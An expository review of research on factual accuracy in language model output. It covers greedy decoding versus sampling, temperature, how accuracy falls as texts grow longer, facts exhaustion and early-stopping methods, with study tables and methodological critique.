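Even with greedy decoding, a fifth of the named entities from Lee and colleagues' largest model did not match the article. Some errors mixed up similar names. For example, the model credited the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Other errors were inventions, such as the Lutheran minister. In both cases the false continuation was the most probable one, so removing randomness could not have prevented the error. Accuracy has also fallen with length in texts written with greedy decoding.

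Decoding methods without random sampling also differ in factual consistency. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, while beam search keeps several partial texts and continues those with the highest overall probability. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that beam search generally produces more factually consistent summaries than greedy decoding.

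A model can answer wrongly under greedy decoding even when the right answer is in its distribution. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 factual questions each, with answers of one to three tokens. For the first token of each answer, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

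One such question had Saint Basil's Cathedral as its answer. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, and forms of the correct answer had about 0.50 in total. But the most probable token was "Mos", with 0.31, so greedy decoding picked it. A random draw would have begun the correct answer about half the time.

Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. The table shows the smallest and largest model from each family.

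| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Of these, wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

The last column gives the clearest evidence, and its values are much smaller, from 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers across the nine models. In the other commitment failures, about 80% of them, the first token matched the correct answer but the rest did not. A model might write "Adam Levine" where the answer is Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" covers every Adam the model could have named, so it can exceed 0.2 even when the probability of "Adam Smith" is low.

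Cases like Saint Basil's, where several spellings split the probability of the right answer, occurred mostly in small models and in models without instruction tuning. In the large instruction-tuned models, one spelling held nearly all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token had more, on average about 1.5 times as much as all forms of the right answer together. It is debatable whether such a model "knows" the answer, as the paper's subtitle claims. But the findings show that the most probable answer can be wrong while a less probable one is right, and greedy decoding makes this kind of error every time.

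Sampling would rescue some of these answers and spoil others that greedy decoding gets right. For a calibrated model the losses would at least equal the gains. Yeom and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so they did not measure the balance. (A program can also sample several versions of a sentence and choose among them, which makes use of the variety without accepting every draw.)

### Temperature in newer models

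Yeom and colleagues also found that instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.3 in the versions without instruction tuning. A random draw changes the outcome less often when one token has more of the probability. This may be why temperature matters less in recent measurements than the 2022 results would suggest.

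Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report the largest effect in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They asked five models short factual questions at temperatures up to 2.0, ten times at each setting. Accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. But the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could not rise above its starting level. The test shows that a high temperature can turn correct answers into wrong ones, but it leaves out the questions on which random sampling might have corrected a wrong answer.

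Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, kept both kinds of question. Their test has 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. A complete answer has to give every documented version. They ran four recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at temperatures 0 and 1 with all other settings the same. The share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The share of failed answers, which contained an incorrect version or no correct one, differed by at most 1.4 points. It was slightly lower at temperature 0 for three models and slightly higher for the fourth.

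Results are similar when the facts are in the prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points with the shortest documents, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

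Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was invented. On these questions, temperature 0 did best in 47% of combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did best in the other 53%. If temperature made no difference, temperature 0 would do best about 25% of the time, so Roig's conclusion that it can increase hallucination for most models is too strong.

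Roig's clearest finding is that models given long documents were more likely at temperature 0 to get stuck repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens of documents, this happened in 14% of responses at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. The loops that Lee and colleagues saw in 2022 still occur in much newer models, though mainly when the context is very long.

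These tests used short answers or supplied documents, so their results may not hold for long texts written from memory, where even a small effect per claim would add up. If sampling raised the chance of error from 5% to 6% per claim, a text of 60 independent claims would have 3.6 false ones on average instead of 3, and the chance that it had no false claims would fall from 4.6% to 2.4%. A test with a few hundred short questions could easily miss a difference of one percentage point.

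### Models that no longer offer the setting

Users of several leading models can no longer choose greedy decoding. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens), and warns that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, which covers an earlier model in the series, says temperature must be 1 or unset and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset, which is very close to plain sampling.

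Developers using these models therefore can't reduce factual errors by lowering the temperature, and outside researchers can't repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison on them. Both are possible with open-weight models, although the recommended settings for many of those also add a good deal of randomness. Pan and colleagues followed the recommended settings for their main results, running the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95, and the OLMo models at temperature 0.6.

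## How factual error changes with length in measured outputs

LeCun's formula assumes a fixed error rate, so only measurement can show whether claims become less reliable as a text goes on. Some researchers check each claim in a text and compare early claims with late ones. Others label each response as a whole as faulty or clean and compare short responses with long ones. These labels show how often a response is free of error, but they can't show by themselves that factual precision falls.

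### Early and late claims in the same text

*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) scored individual claims in long answers from models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Later sentences tended to be less accurate and to contain more unsupported claims. When asked whether their own claims were correct, the models rejected some of the unsupported ones, which suggests that missing knowledge does not explain every error. The number of unsupported claims could also rise while these self-assessments stayed much the same. The paper calls this rise a likely artifact of writing at length, but that description does not explain why it happens.

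Summaries are easier to check, because the source document contains everything they should say. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split the summaries into claims, and a separate model scored each claim from 0 to 1 on how strongly the source supported it. They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. The table gives some of the results for long summaries, which could be up to 30% as long as the source.

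| Model | Source, in tokens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
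| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

A decline towards the end of a long summary is common, but not every model shows one. Across all eight source lengths, Llama's average fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined, and Llama did so again on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral's average was about 0.80 at the start and 0.82 at the end, although its last fifth was the weakest for sources of 5,000 and 8,000 tokens.

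These scores measure how well the source supports each claim, so 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the claims were false. The scoring model compared each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a faithful closing sentence that draws on several parts of a document could still score badly. Yang and colleagues tested a related possibility, that summaries are naturally less well supported towards the end, by scoring human-written summaries of news articles. The scores of these summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while those of Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 in the final part. That makes the scoring method a less likely explanation for Llama's decline, unless people end their summaries with a different kind of sentence.

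The decline also seems to depend on how much of the summary is finished, and not only on how many tokens the model has written. Yang and colleagues mention summaries of 45 sentences for the 8,000-token sources. The first fifth of such a summary is nine sentences, which is not much less text than a whole summary of a 1,000-token source could contain. Llama averaged 0.76 over that first fifth, but in the summaries of short sources it had already dropped to 0.69 by the third fifth. If errors simply built up with every token, the two should have declined at about the same distance from the start. Overall accuracy did not fall as the summaries grew, either. A GPT-4-based evaluator that checks each sentence against the source gave Llama's long summaries 83.3% for 1,000-token sources and 86.8% for 8,000-token sources, with no steady trend in between. (The sources differed as well as the summaries,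 so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same documents.)

Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's attention shifts from the source to its own earlier output. In Llama, attention to the summary's own text was much higher for the last sentence than for the first or middle one, while in Mistral it was similar for all three. This pattern fits the results, but it is a correlation based mainly on two contrasting models. In another test, a program had Llama summarise each 7,000-token source in pieces and then merge the partial summaries. The last fifth of the summary then scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 when Llama wrote the summary in one go.

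### Picture descriptions

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked three older models, LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, to describe 500 photographs. They checked whether each object mentioned was in the photograph and recorded where it appeared in the description, as a fraction of the description's length. Objects that were not in the photograph were more common late in the description, just as unsupported claims were more common late in most of the summaries.

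Zheng and colleagues then changed the context in two separate tests. In one, they cropped each photograph to a central square of about a third of its area. In the other, they added two sentences about the photograph to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier, and the more description the prompt contained, the earlier they appeared.

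Their explanation is that the model first names the objects it recognises. When few are left, it adds objects that would fit the scene but may not be in it. Cropping removes some recognisable objects, and a description in the prompt already mentions some, so the model starts adding doubtful ones sooner.

Cropping gives cleaner evidence than adding sentences to the prompt, because it adds no text. Extra sentences lengthen the context, so the same shift would be expected if errors grew with the total amount of text.

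Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each photograph. Only about 30% of the false mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five descriptions. Independent random errors would rarely repeat the same absent object, so the photograph's contents probably prompt many of the false mentions, as when a laid table leads a model to mention a fork that isn't there.

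The paper concludes that the risk comes from reliance on context and not from length itself. The experiments don't fully support this, because they changed the context but never varied length while keeping the context the same. They do show that where errors appear can change a good deal for reasons other than the number of tokens written.

### A study without a decline

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline as a side question in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, and found that the share of false claims did not rise systematically towards the end of answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, and a larger Llama model checked each claim against collected evidence.

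This result covers only short texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues plotted answers with up to 6 claims and answers with 7 to 12, and had too few longer answers to draw firm conclusions. If the answers were as dense with claims as ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study, 12 claims would fill little more than fifty words. The answers may have been somewhat longer, because Vazhentsev and colleagues first removed about a fifth of the claims as too vague to check alone, such as "He rose to international fame".

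The subjects may also matter, because if a model has little information about an obscure subject, its first claim may be as doubtful as its tenth, and accuracy can't fall much further. The result is therefore compatible with a decline over several hundred words, but it is evidence against the idea that every additional claim makes the next one noticeably less reliable.

### Short and long responses compared

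Studies that score whole responses report much larger differences, partly because a longer response has more chances to contain an error. The clearest example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked every hallucination, meaning a passage that the supplied documents contradicted or did not support. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, sorted 1,959 of these responses, all by Llama 2 13B, into five groups by length. The share of responses containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

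Suppose again that every claim is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. Since 73% of the short responses contain no error, a response with m times as many claims would contain no error with probability 0.73^m.

| Claims in the longest responses, relative to the shortest | Responses with an error |
|---|---|
| The same number | 27% |
| Twice as many | 47% |
| Three times | 61% |
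| Four times | 72% |
| Six times | 85% |

If the longest responses had six times as many claims as the shortest, that would explain the whole rise with no change in accuracy per claim. For example, if 6.1% of all claims were wrong, 27% of 5-claim responses and 85% of 30-claim responses would contain an error. If the longest responses had only three times as many claims, the same error rate would put errors in 61% of them, and something else would have to explain the other 24 percentage points. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages and did not count claims, so the percentages alone can't show whether accuracy per claim changed with length.

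A response also counts as faulty no matter how small the fault is, so a long response can count as faulty even when almost all of it is sound. Of the 1,110 faulty responses from Llama 2 13B, 631 had less than a tenth of their tokens marked, and only 90 had a quarter or more.

RAGTruth also mixes three tasks: summarising, answering questions from a passage and turning structured data into prose. If one task is harder and also produces longer responses, length will appear to cause errors that come from the task. Agnimo and colleagues state that their length groups do not isolate a causal effect. The association between length and error also varies between closely related models. In a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one clean response, the faulty one is longer about 75% of the time for Llama 2 13B but only 60% of the time for Llama 2 7B. Chance would give 50%.

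*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, shows that the type of question can strongly affect both length and error. Six models each answered three prompts about each of 856 X-ray images, producing 15,408 answers. A program marked an answer as hallucinated if the answer named a finding absent from labels based on the radiologist's report, or left out one that was present. Length and hallucination had a rank correlation of 0.44. Hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones.

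The three prompts set very different tasks: describing all findings, stating whether a particular finding was present, and giving a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers, with average length in characters in brackets.

| Model | All findings | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% (2,084) | 29.8% (339) | 96.5% (2,752) |
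| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% (1,229) | 20.8% (187) | 97.2% (1,834) |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% (1,609) | 33.9% (367) | 98.6% (1,399) |
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% (128) | 27.6% (82) | 79.1% (128) |

A yes-or-no question needs only a short answer, with little room for mistakes, while a differential diagnosis needs a longer one and encourages speculation, especially when the image is normal. Pooling all three prompts will therefore produce a positive correlation between length and errors, even if length has no effect on errors among answers to the same prompt.

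Comparisons within the table also suggest that length does not determine the error rate. InternVL2's differential diagnoses were shorter than its descriptions but contained errors slightly more often. BiomedCLIP, which selects findings from a fixed list instead of writing prose, was wrong 79% of the time with 128-character outputs. Across all prompts, GPT-5.1 wrote about 60% more than Gemini 3 Flash, but both hallucinated in 71% of answers.

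Wang and Li propose using length as a warning sign of errors, which can work even if length doesn't cause them. They also recommend yes-or-no questions where practical, since switching to them from open descriptions lowered the hallucination rate by 18 to 75 percentage points in the models that write free text. But much of that drop may come from asking for less information. A doctor who needs all the findings would have to ask many questions, and each answer could be wrong.

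### Long answers with almost no recorded errors

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, report that surprisingly few long answers were labelled "hallucinated". To train a hallucination detector, they used labelled answers to prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual responses. In the longer of two settings, which allowed 1,024 tokens, answers averaged 922 tokens for Mistral Nemo 12B and 983 for Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote 1,000 training answers before filtering. Of the answers retained, 69 from Mistral and 35 from Llama were labelled "hallucinated".

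If these counts are right, nearly all of the long answers were free of error, which is hard to believe. At the claim density of ChatGPT's biographies, a 983-token answer would contain around 165 claims. If 96% of such answers contained no error and errors were independent, only about one claim in 4,000 would be false. Explanatory prose probably contains fewer checkable claims than a biography, but even with 50 claims per answer, the error rate would be below one in 1,000.

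The labelling method is a more likely explanation. GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole from its own knowledge, without searching or splitting the answer into claims, so it could easily overlook a wrong date in the middle of 900 tokens. The researchers also had it recheck every answer it had first called hallucinated and discarded those it then judged factual. It did not recheck the answers it had first called factual, so the procedure could remove false alarms but not find missed errors.

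A comparison with the shorter setting, which allowed 256 tokens, also cannot isolate the effect of length. The prompt asked for a certain number of words and a numbered list of distinct aspects, each explained in four to five sentences. Both the word count and the number of aspects changed with the token limit, and a prompt that sets out a structure may change what a model writes as well as how much. Fujikawa and Sato say they cannot attribute differences between the two settings to length alone.

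### Different claims and imperfect judges

Early and late claims in the same text answer the same prompt, so comparing them avoids the problem of different questions. But late claims may be of a different kind, as Vazhentsev and colleagues mention. Suppose a model gets 2% of the main facts about a person wrong and 10% of the minor details, wherever they appear. If main facts make up 80% of the claims in the first part of a biography and 20% in the last part, with minor details making up the rest, precision falls from 96.4% to 91.6%. The ending is less accurate because it contains more minor details, and the model would have made the same mistakes if it had started with them.

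Numbering sentences from the start of a text also creates a problem, because only long texts have a thirtieth sentence. If models write long answers mainly on certain subjects, the average for late sentences mostly reflects those subjects, while the average for early sentences reflects all of them. Yang and colleagues avoided this by dividing every summary into fifths, so that each summary contributed to every average. However, this method counts the last fifth of a short summary as the same position as the last fifth of a long one.

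Automatic judges add uncertainty, especially for long answers. Agnimo and colleagues rescored a set of long answers, replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with a Qwen model of similar size and keeping the answers, extracted claims and evidence the same. For answers by Mistral 7B, the two judges agreed on only 72% of the pass-or-fail labels. The rank correlation between their quality scores was 0.43 for those answers and about 0.93 for answers by the two Llama 2 models. On short answers, the judges' labels agreed closely. A small decline in accuracy with length could therefore appear under one judge and disappear under another.

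The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, appear only in the X-ray study, which scored whole answers. The evidence that accuracy falls as a text goes on comes from older models, many of them small.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of question type, researchers have to request short and long texts on the same subjects. Zhao and colleagues did this by varying only the requested length.

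## Running out of reliable facts

A model asked for 100 words about a person can keep to what it knows best, such as the person's occupation and most famous work. To write 500 words, it has to add minor posts, relatives and exact dates, which it may know less well. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion, and they conclude that it is the main reason longer answers are less accurate. In their account, the number of tokens and earlier mistakes have little effect.

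### The same subjects at five lengths

Using greedy decoding, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Palace of Versailles and the Hendra virus. The prompt asked for a detailed text containing only accurate information, and only the target length varied, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. They then checked every claim with BAFE, their two-stage evaluator.

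For biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages understate the change, because a 500-word text also contains the safe material from the start. Suppose that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and that a longer text repeats the content of the shorter one with the same precision. The precision m of the 400 added words in a biography then follows from

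100 × 94.5% + 400 × m = 500 × 90.5%

which gives m = 89.5%. The same subtraction works for any two lengths.

| Part of the text | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 (measured) | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Words 101–200 (estimated) | 89.9% | – |
| Words 201–500 (estimated) | 89.4% | – |
| Words 101–500 (estimated) | 89.5% | 96.6% |

In the biographies, the error rate nearly doubles after the first 100 words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes. GPT-4o seems to have a few very safe facts to open with and a much larger stock of fairly reliable ones. If it were steadily using up its reliable facts, as "exhaustion" suggests, the error rate should keep rising. Biographies written without a length target show the same pattern, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

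### Testing three causes

Zhao and colleagues tested facts exhaustion against two other explanations: that early mistakes cause later ones, and that a longer context by itself makes a model less accurate.

To look for mistakes that cause further mistakes, they marked each claim in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then computed the correlation between each claim and the one k places later:

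rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark for claim t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims two to eight places apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about the same result, and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.18 between neighbours.

Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when errors are rare. With an overall error rate of 10%, it means a 19% chance of error after a false claim and 9% after a true one. But the effect fades too quickly to explain the decline. If each claim depends only on the one before, a mistake adds less than one percentage point to the risk of error two claims later, so the error rate would settle within a few claims and stay level. Some of the correlation may also come from the way BAFE splits sentences, since one wrong date can produce two false claims.

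In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a model falsify a detail in the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from the original sentence and from the false one.

| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
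| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The text after the false sentence was no less accurate overall. It scored a little higher, which may be because it was slightly shorter, with 58.6 claims on average instead of 60.4.

In the test of context length, the prompt asked for a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. Only the length of the opening section varied, and BAFE scored only the career section. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision on the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. A longer opening section would normally contain more mistakes, so these results also count against the idea that mistakes accumulate.

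The test of facts exhaustion compared 400-word responses on one topic with 400-word responses on two. In the first setting, GPT-4o wrote one response on a single topic, such as early life, and a separate response on another. In the other setting, it wrote two responses that each covered both topics in 200 words apiece, and it switched the order of the topics between them. Both settings therefore produced 400 words on each topic.

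| Topics | One topic per response | Two topics per response |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

Across the three pairs of topics, covering two topics per response raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points. For early life and personal life, the subtraction used above gives a precision of about 80% for the second 200 words on a topic, compared with 85% for the first 200. Subject matter also makes a large difference, since these 400-word texts on early life or personal life were much less accurate than 500-word general biographies.

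### How well the tests support the explanation

The experiments rule out a large effect of context length, at least up to 450 words of earlier text from GPT-4o. The evidence for facts exhaustion is good but less conclusive. Apart from the correlations, all the evidence on causes comes from one model. The effects are a few percentage points, and BAFE, the evaluator used to measure them, disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims. If BAFE missed the evidence for minor details, it could have wrongly rejected a larger share of claims in the added words than in the first 100. A difference of five percentage points would account for the whole decline in the biographies. The comparison of topics has the same weakness, because a longer text on one topic also goes into finer detail.

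That comparison also favours the two-topic setting, which produces two short accounts of each topic that probably repeat many of the same facts. The 800 words are more accurate, but they are likely to contain less information than two full 400-word accounts.

The planted mistakes were minor because Zhao and colleagues' prompt asked for a small change that left the main point of the biography intact. Little else in a biography of Harrison Ford depends on his birthday. In another example, the false sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, but GPT-4o still went on to describe his show in Cleveland. It also left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong when continuing from the true sentence. A false profession would have been harder to ignore, and mistakes do carry forward in tasks where each step uses the result of the last.

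One of the paper's own examples, a set of biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, fits the explanation poorly. Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. The 100-word and 500-word biographies give the right date, but the 200-, 300- and 400-word versions give 2009. For the year he first became a judge, the three shortest versions give 1997, the 400-word version gives 1994 and the 500-word version gives 2000. All five versions include both dates, so the errors did not come from GPT-4o adding new facts to fill a longer text. Its recall of the dates was unreliable, and the surrounding wording seems to have affected which date it wrote, even with greedy decoding.

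### True claims first, false claims later

If a model uses its best facts first, true claims should cluster at the start of a text. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured this in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B. They use "semantic drift" for a growing loss of truth, relevance or coherence as a text goes on, and their score measures how cleanly a text divides into a true part followed by a false part. For a text of N claims, a program tries every split point k and takes the best value of

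½ × (share of the first k claims that are supported + share of the other N − k that are unsupported)

A text whose claims are all true up to some point and all false afterwards scores 1. In one example, 88% of the claims before the best split are supported and 78% of those after it are unsupported, so the score is their average, 0.83.

Llama 2 70B's average score was 0.78. Choosing the best split raises the score even when the claims are in random order, so Spataru and colleagues also shuffled the claims. By that test, drift was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies. It usually started early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split came within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten supported claims before the first unsupported one. For example, a biography of the rugby player Steve Cummins contained one correct fact followed by a list of clubs he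 never played for.

Smaller Llama 2 models, Falcon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all had average drift scores between 0.76 and 0.80, although their precision ranged from 25% to 54%. A better model can therefore make fewer mistakes without a change in how they are distributed through the text. The evaluator checked claims only against Wikipedia, so the scores overstate drift if true details missing from Wikipedia tend to come late in the text.

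### From facts to inventions to repetition

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) deliberately asked models for more facts than they knew. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The researchers wrote 95 such questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, and labelled each item in the output as correct, invented or repeated.

Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023, nearly always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and then repeated itself. Ivgi and colleagues found the same order in the other models and question types they tested. The test's design explains part of this order, because a model can't repeat an answer it hasn't given yet, and correct answers run out. But the models could have mixed invented answers with correct ones from the start, and they mostly didn't.

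The pattern remained when the prompt no longer specified 25 items. The larger Pythia models repeated themselves less than the smaller ones (9.7 times per list compared with 16.4) but invented more items (6.2 compared with 2.9). Raising the temperature also replaced repetitions with inventions, and it reduced the number of correct answers. Readers can easily notice the loops that Lee and colleagues saw under greedy decoding, but they may not recognise an invented item.

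### Newer evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that later claims are often less accurate, but the reason is less clear. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) chose in advance which facts to test. They asked 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters five questions from each of 600 Wikipedia articles, both one at a time and all five in one prompt. When all five were asked together, accuracy fell steadily from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth.

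Models in this test can't choose to start with what they know best, so facts exhaustion could not explain the decline if the five questions were equally hard. But another model, o3-mini-high, wrote the questions and may have put the central facts of each article first. Checking whether accuracy also falls from the first question to the fifth when each is asked separately would distinguish the two explanations. The overall totals provide firmer evidence. Nearly every model answered the same questions more accurately one at a time, so asking for several facts at once itself reduces accuracy somewhat, at least in small models. Missing web evidence is also less of a problem in this test, because the judge compared each answer with a reference answer.

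In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) scored claims by their position in the response for 11 open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, mostly at temperature 1 without a nucleus cut. The error rate rose significantly from the start of a response to the end in 20 of 22 combinations of model and question set. The table shows error rates for the Qwen3 models on a broad set of factual prompts. The end rates are calculated from the published starting rates and relative increases.

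| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | At the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 63% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 17 |

Each larger model makes fewer errors than the next smaller one, at both the start and the end of the text. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, because the relative increase in the error rate grows from 14% in the smallest model to 153% in the largest. This is mostly because larger models start with a lower error rate. In percentage points, the increase does not grow beyond 4 billion parameters.

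Chakrabarti also argues that missing knowledge can't be the whole cause, because errors rose with position even for subjects with no Wikipedia page. The rise was significant for 6 of the 11 models on those subjects, compared with 10 of 11 on subjects with a page. But facts exhaustion would also produce this pattern, since a model can know some facts about an obscure person better than others, and accuracy should fall less when even the opening claims are doubtful.

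The two studies found similar links between neighbouring errors but interpreted them differently. In responses that mixed true and false claims, Qwen3 8B made a false claim 50% of the time after another false one and 29% of the time after a true one. If the accuracy of each claim depends only on that of the previous one, the difference between these rates is the correlation between neighbouring claims, here 0.21. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.18 for a Llama model of the same size and called the effect weak, while Chakrabarti treats it as a main cause of error. Neither correlation alone shows whether one mistake caused the next.

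Some evidence also suggests that the decline depends on the model. *Beyond Precision* tested several models and found a trade-off between precision and recall only in very long answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Stopping sooner

If false claims come mostly at the end, a program can raise precision by ending the text early. Spataru and colleagues tried this on their Llama 2 70B biographies. One method ends the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the model's 5 or 10 most probable next tokens. Another compares each sentence with three further biographies of the same person by the same model, since invented details should differ between them. It ends the text before the first sentence whose inconsistency exceeds that of the opening sentence by a set percentage. For comparison, they also cut each text at its best split point, which requires knowing which claims are true. The last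 column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Stopping rule | Claims per text | Precision | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% | 24.3 |
| Best split point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% | 1.8 |
| End token in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% | 6.1 |
| End token in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% | 1.6 |
| Inconsistency up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% | 6.2 |
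| Inconsistency up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% | 4.3 |
| Inconsistency up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 2.9 |

Checking consistency keeps more true claims than the end-token rule at similar precision, but it takes six to nine times as much computation as writing the biography once. The end-token rule saves computation because the texts are shorter. Both methods lose many true claims. Even the ideal cut removes 58% of the supported claims along with 92% of the unsupported ones.

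That may be worthwhile for a model whose claims are mostly unsupported, but it is not for GPT-4o. At the claim density of ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study, a 100-word biography has about 23 claims and a 500-word one about 113. By Zhao and colleagues' precision figures, stopping at 100 words instead of 500 would avoid 9 or 10 false claims but lose about 80 true ones. The F1@64 score, which combines precision with a recall target of 64 supported claims, would be 0.49 for the short text and 0.95 for the long one.

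Ideally, the model would stop when it runs out of facts. Asking for this didn't work in Ivgi and colleagues' tests, where nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more items when told to list only facts they were sure of. Training may work better. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on sets of diary entries and asked them to recall every entry by one person. Models that were large enough stopped at the right number.

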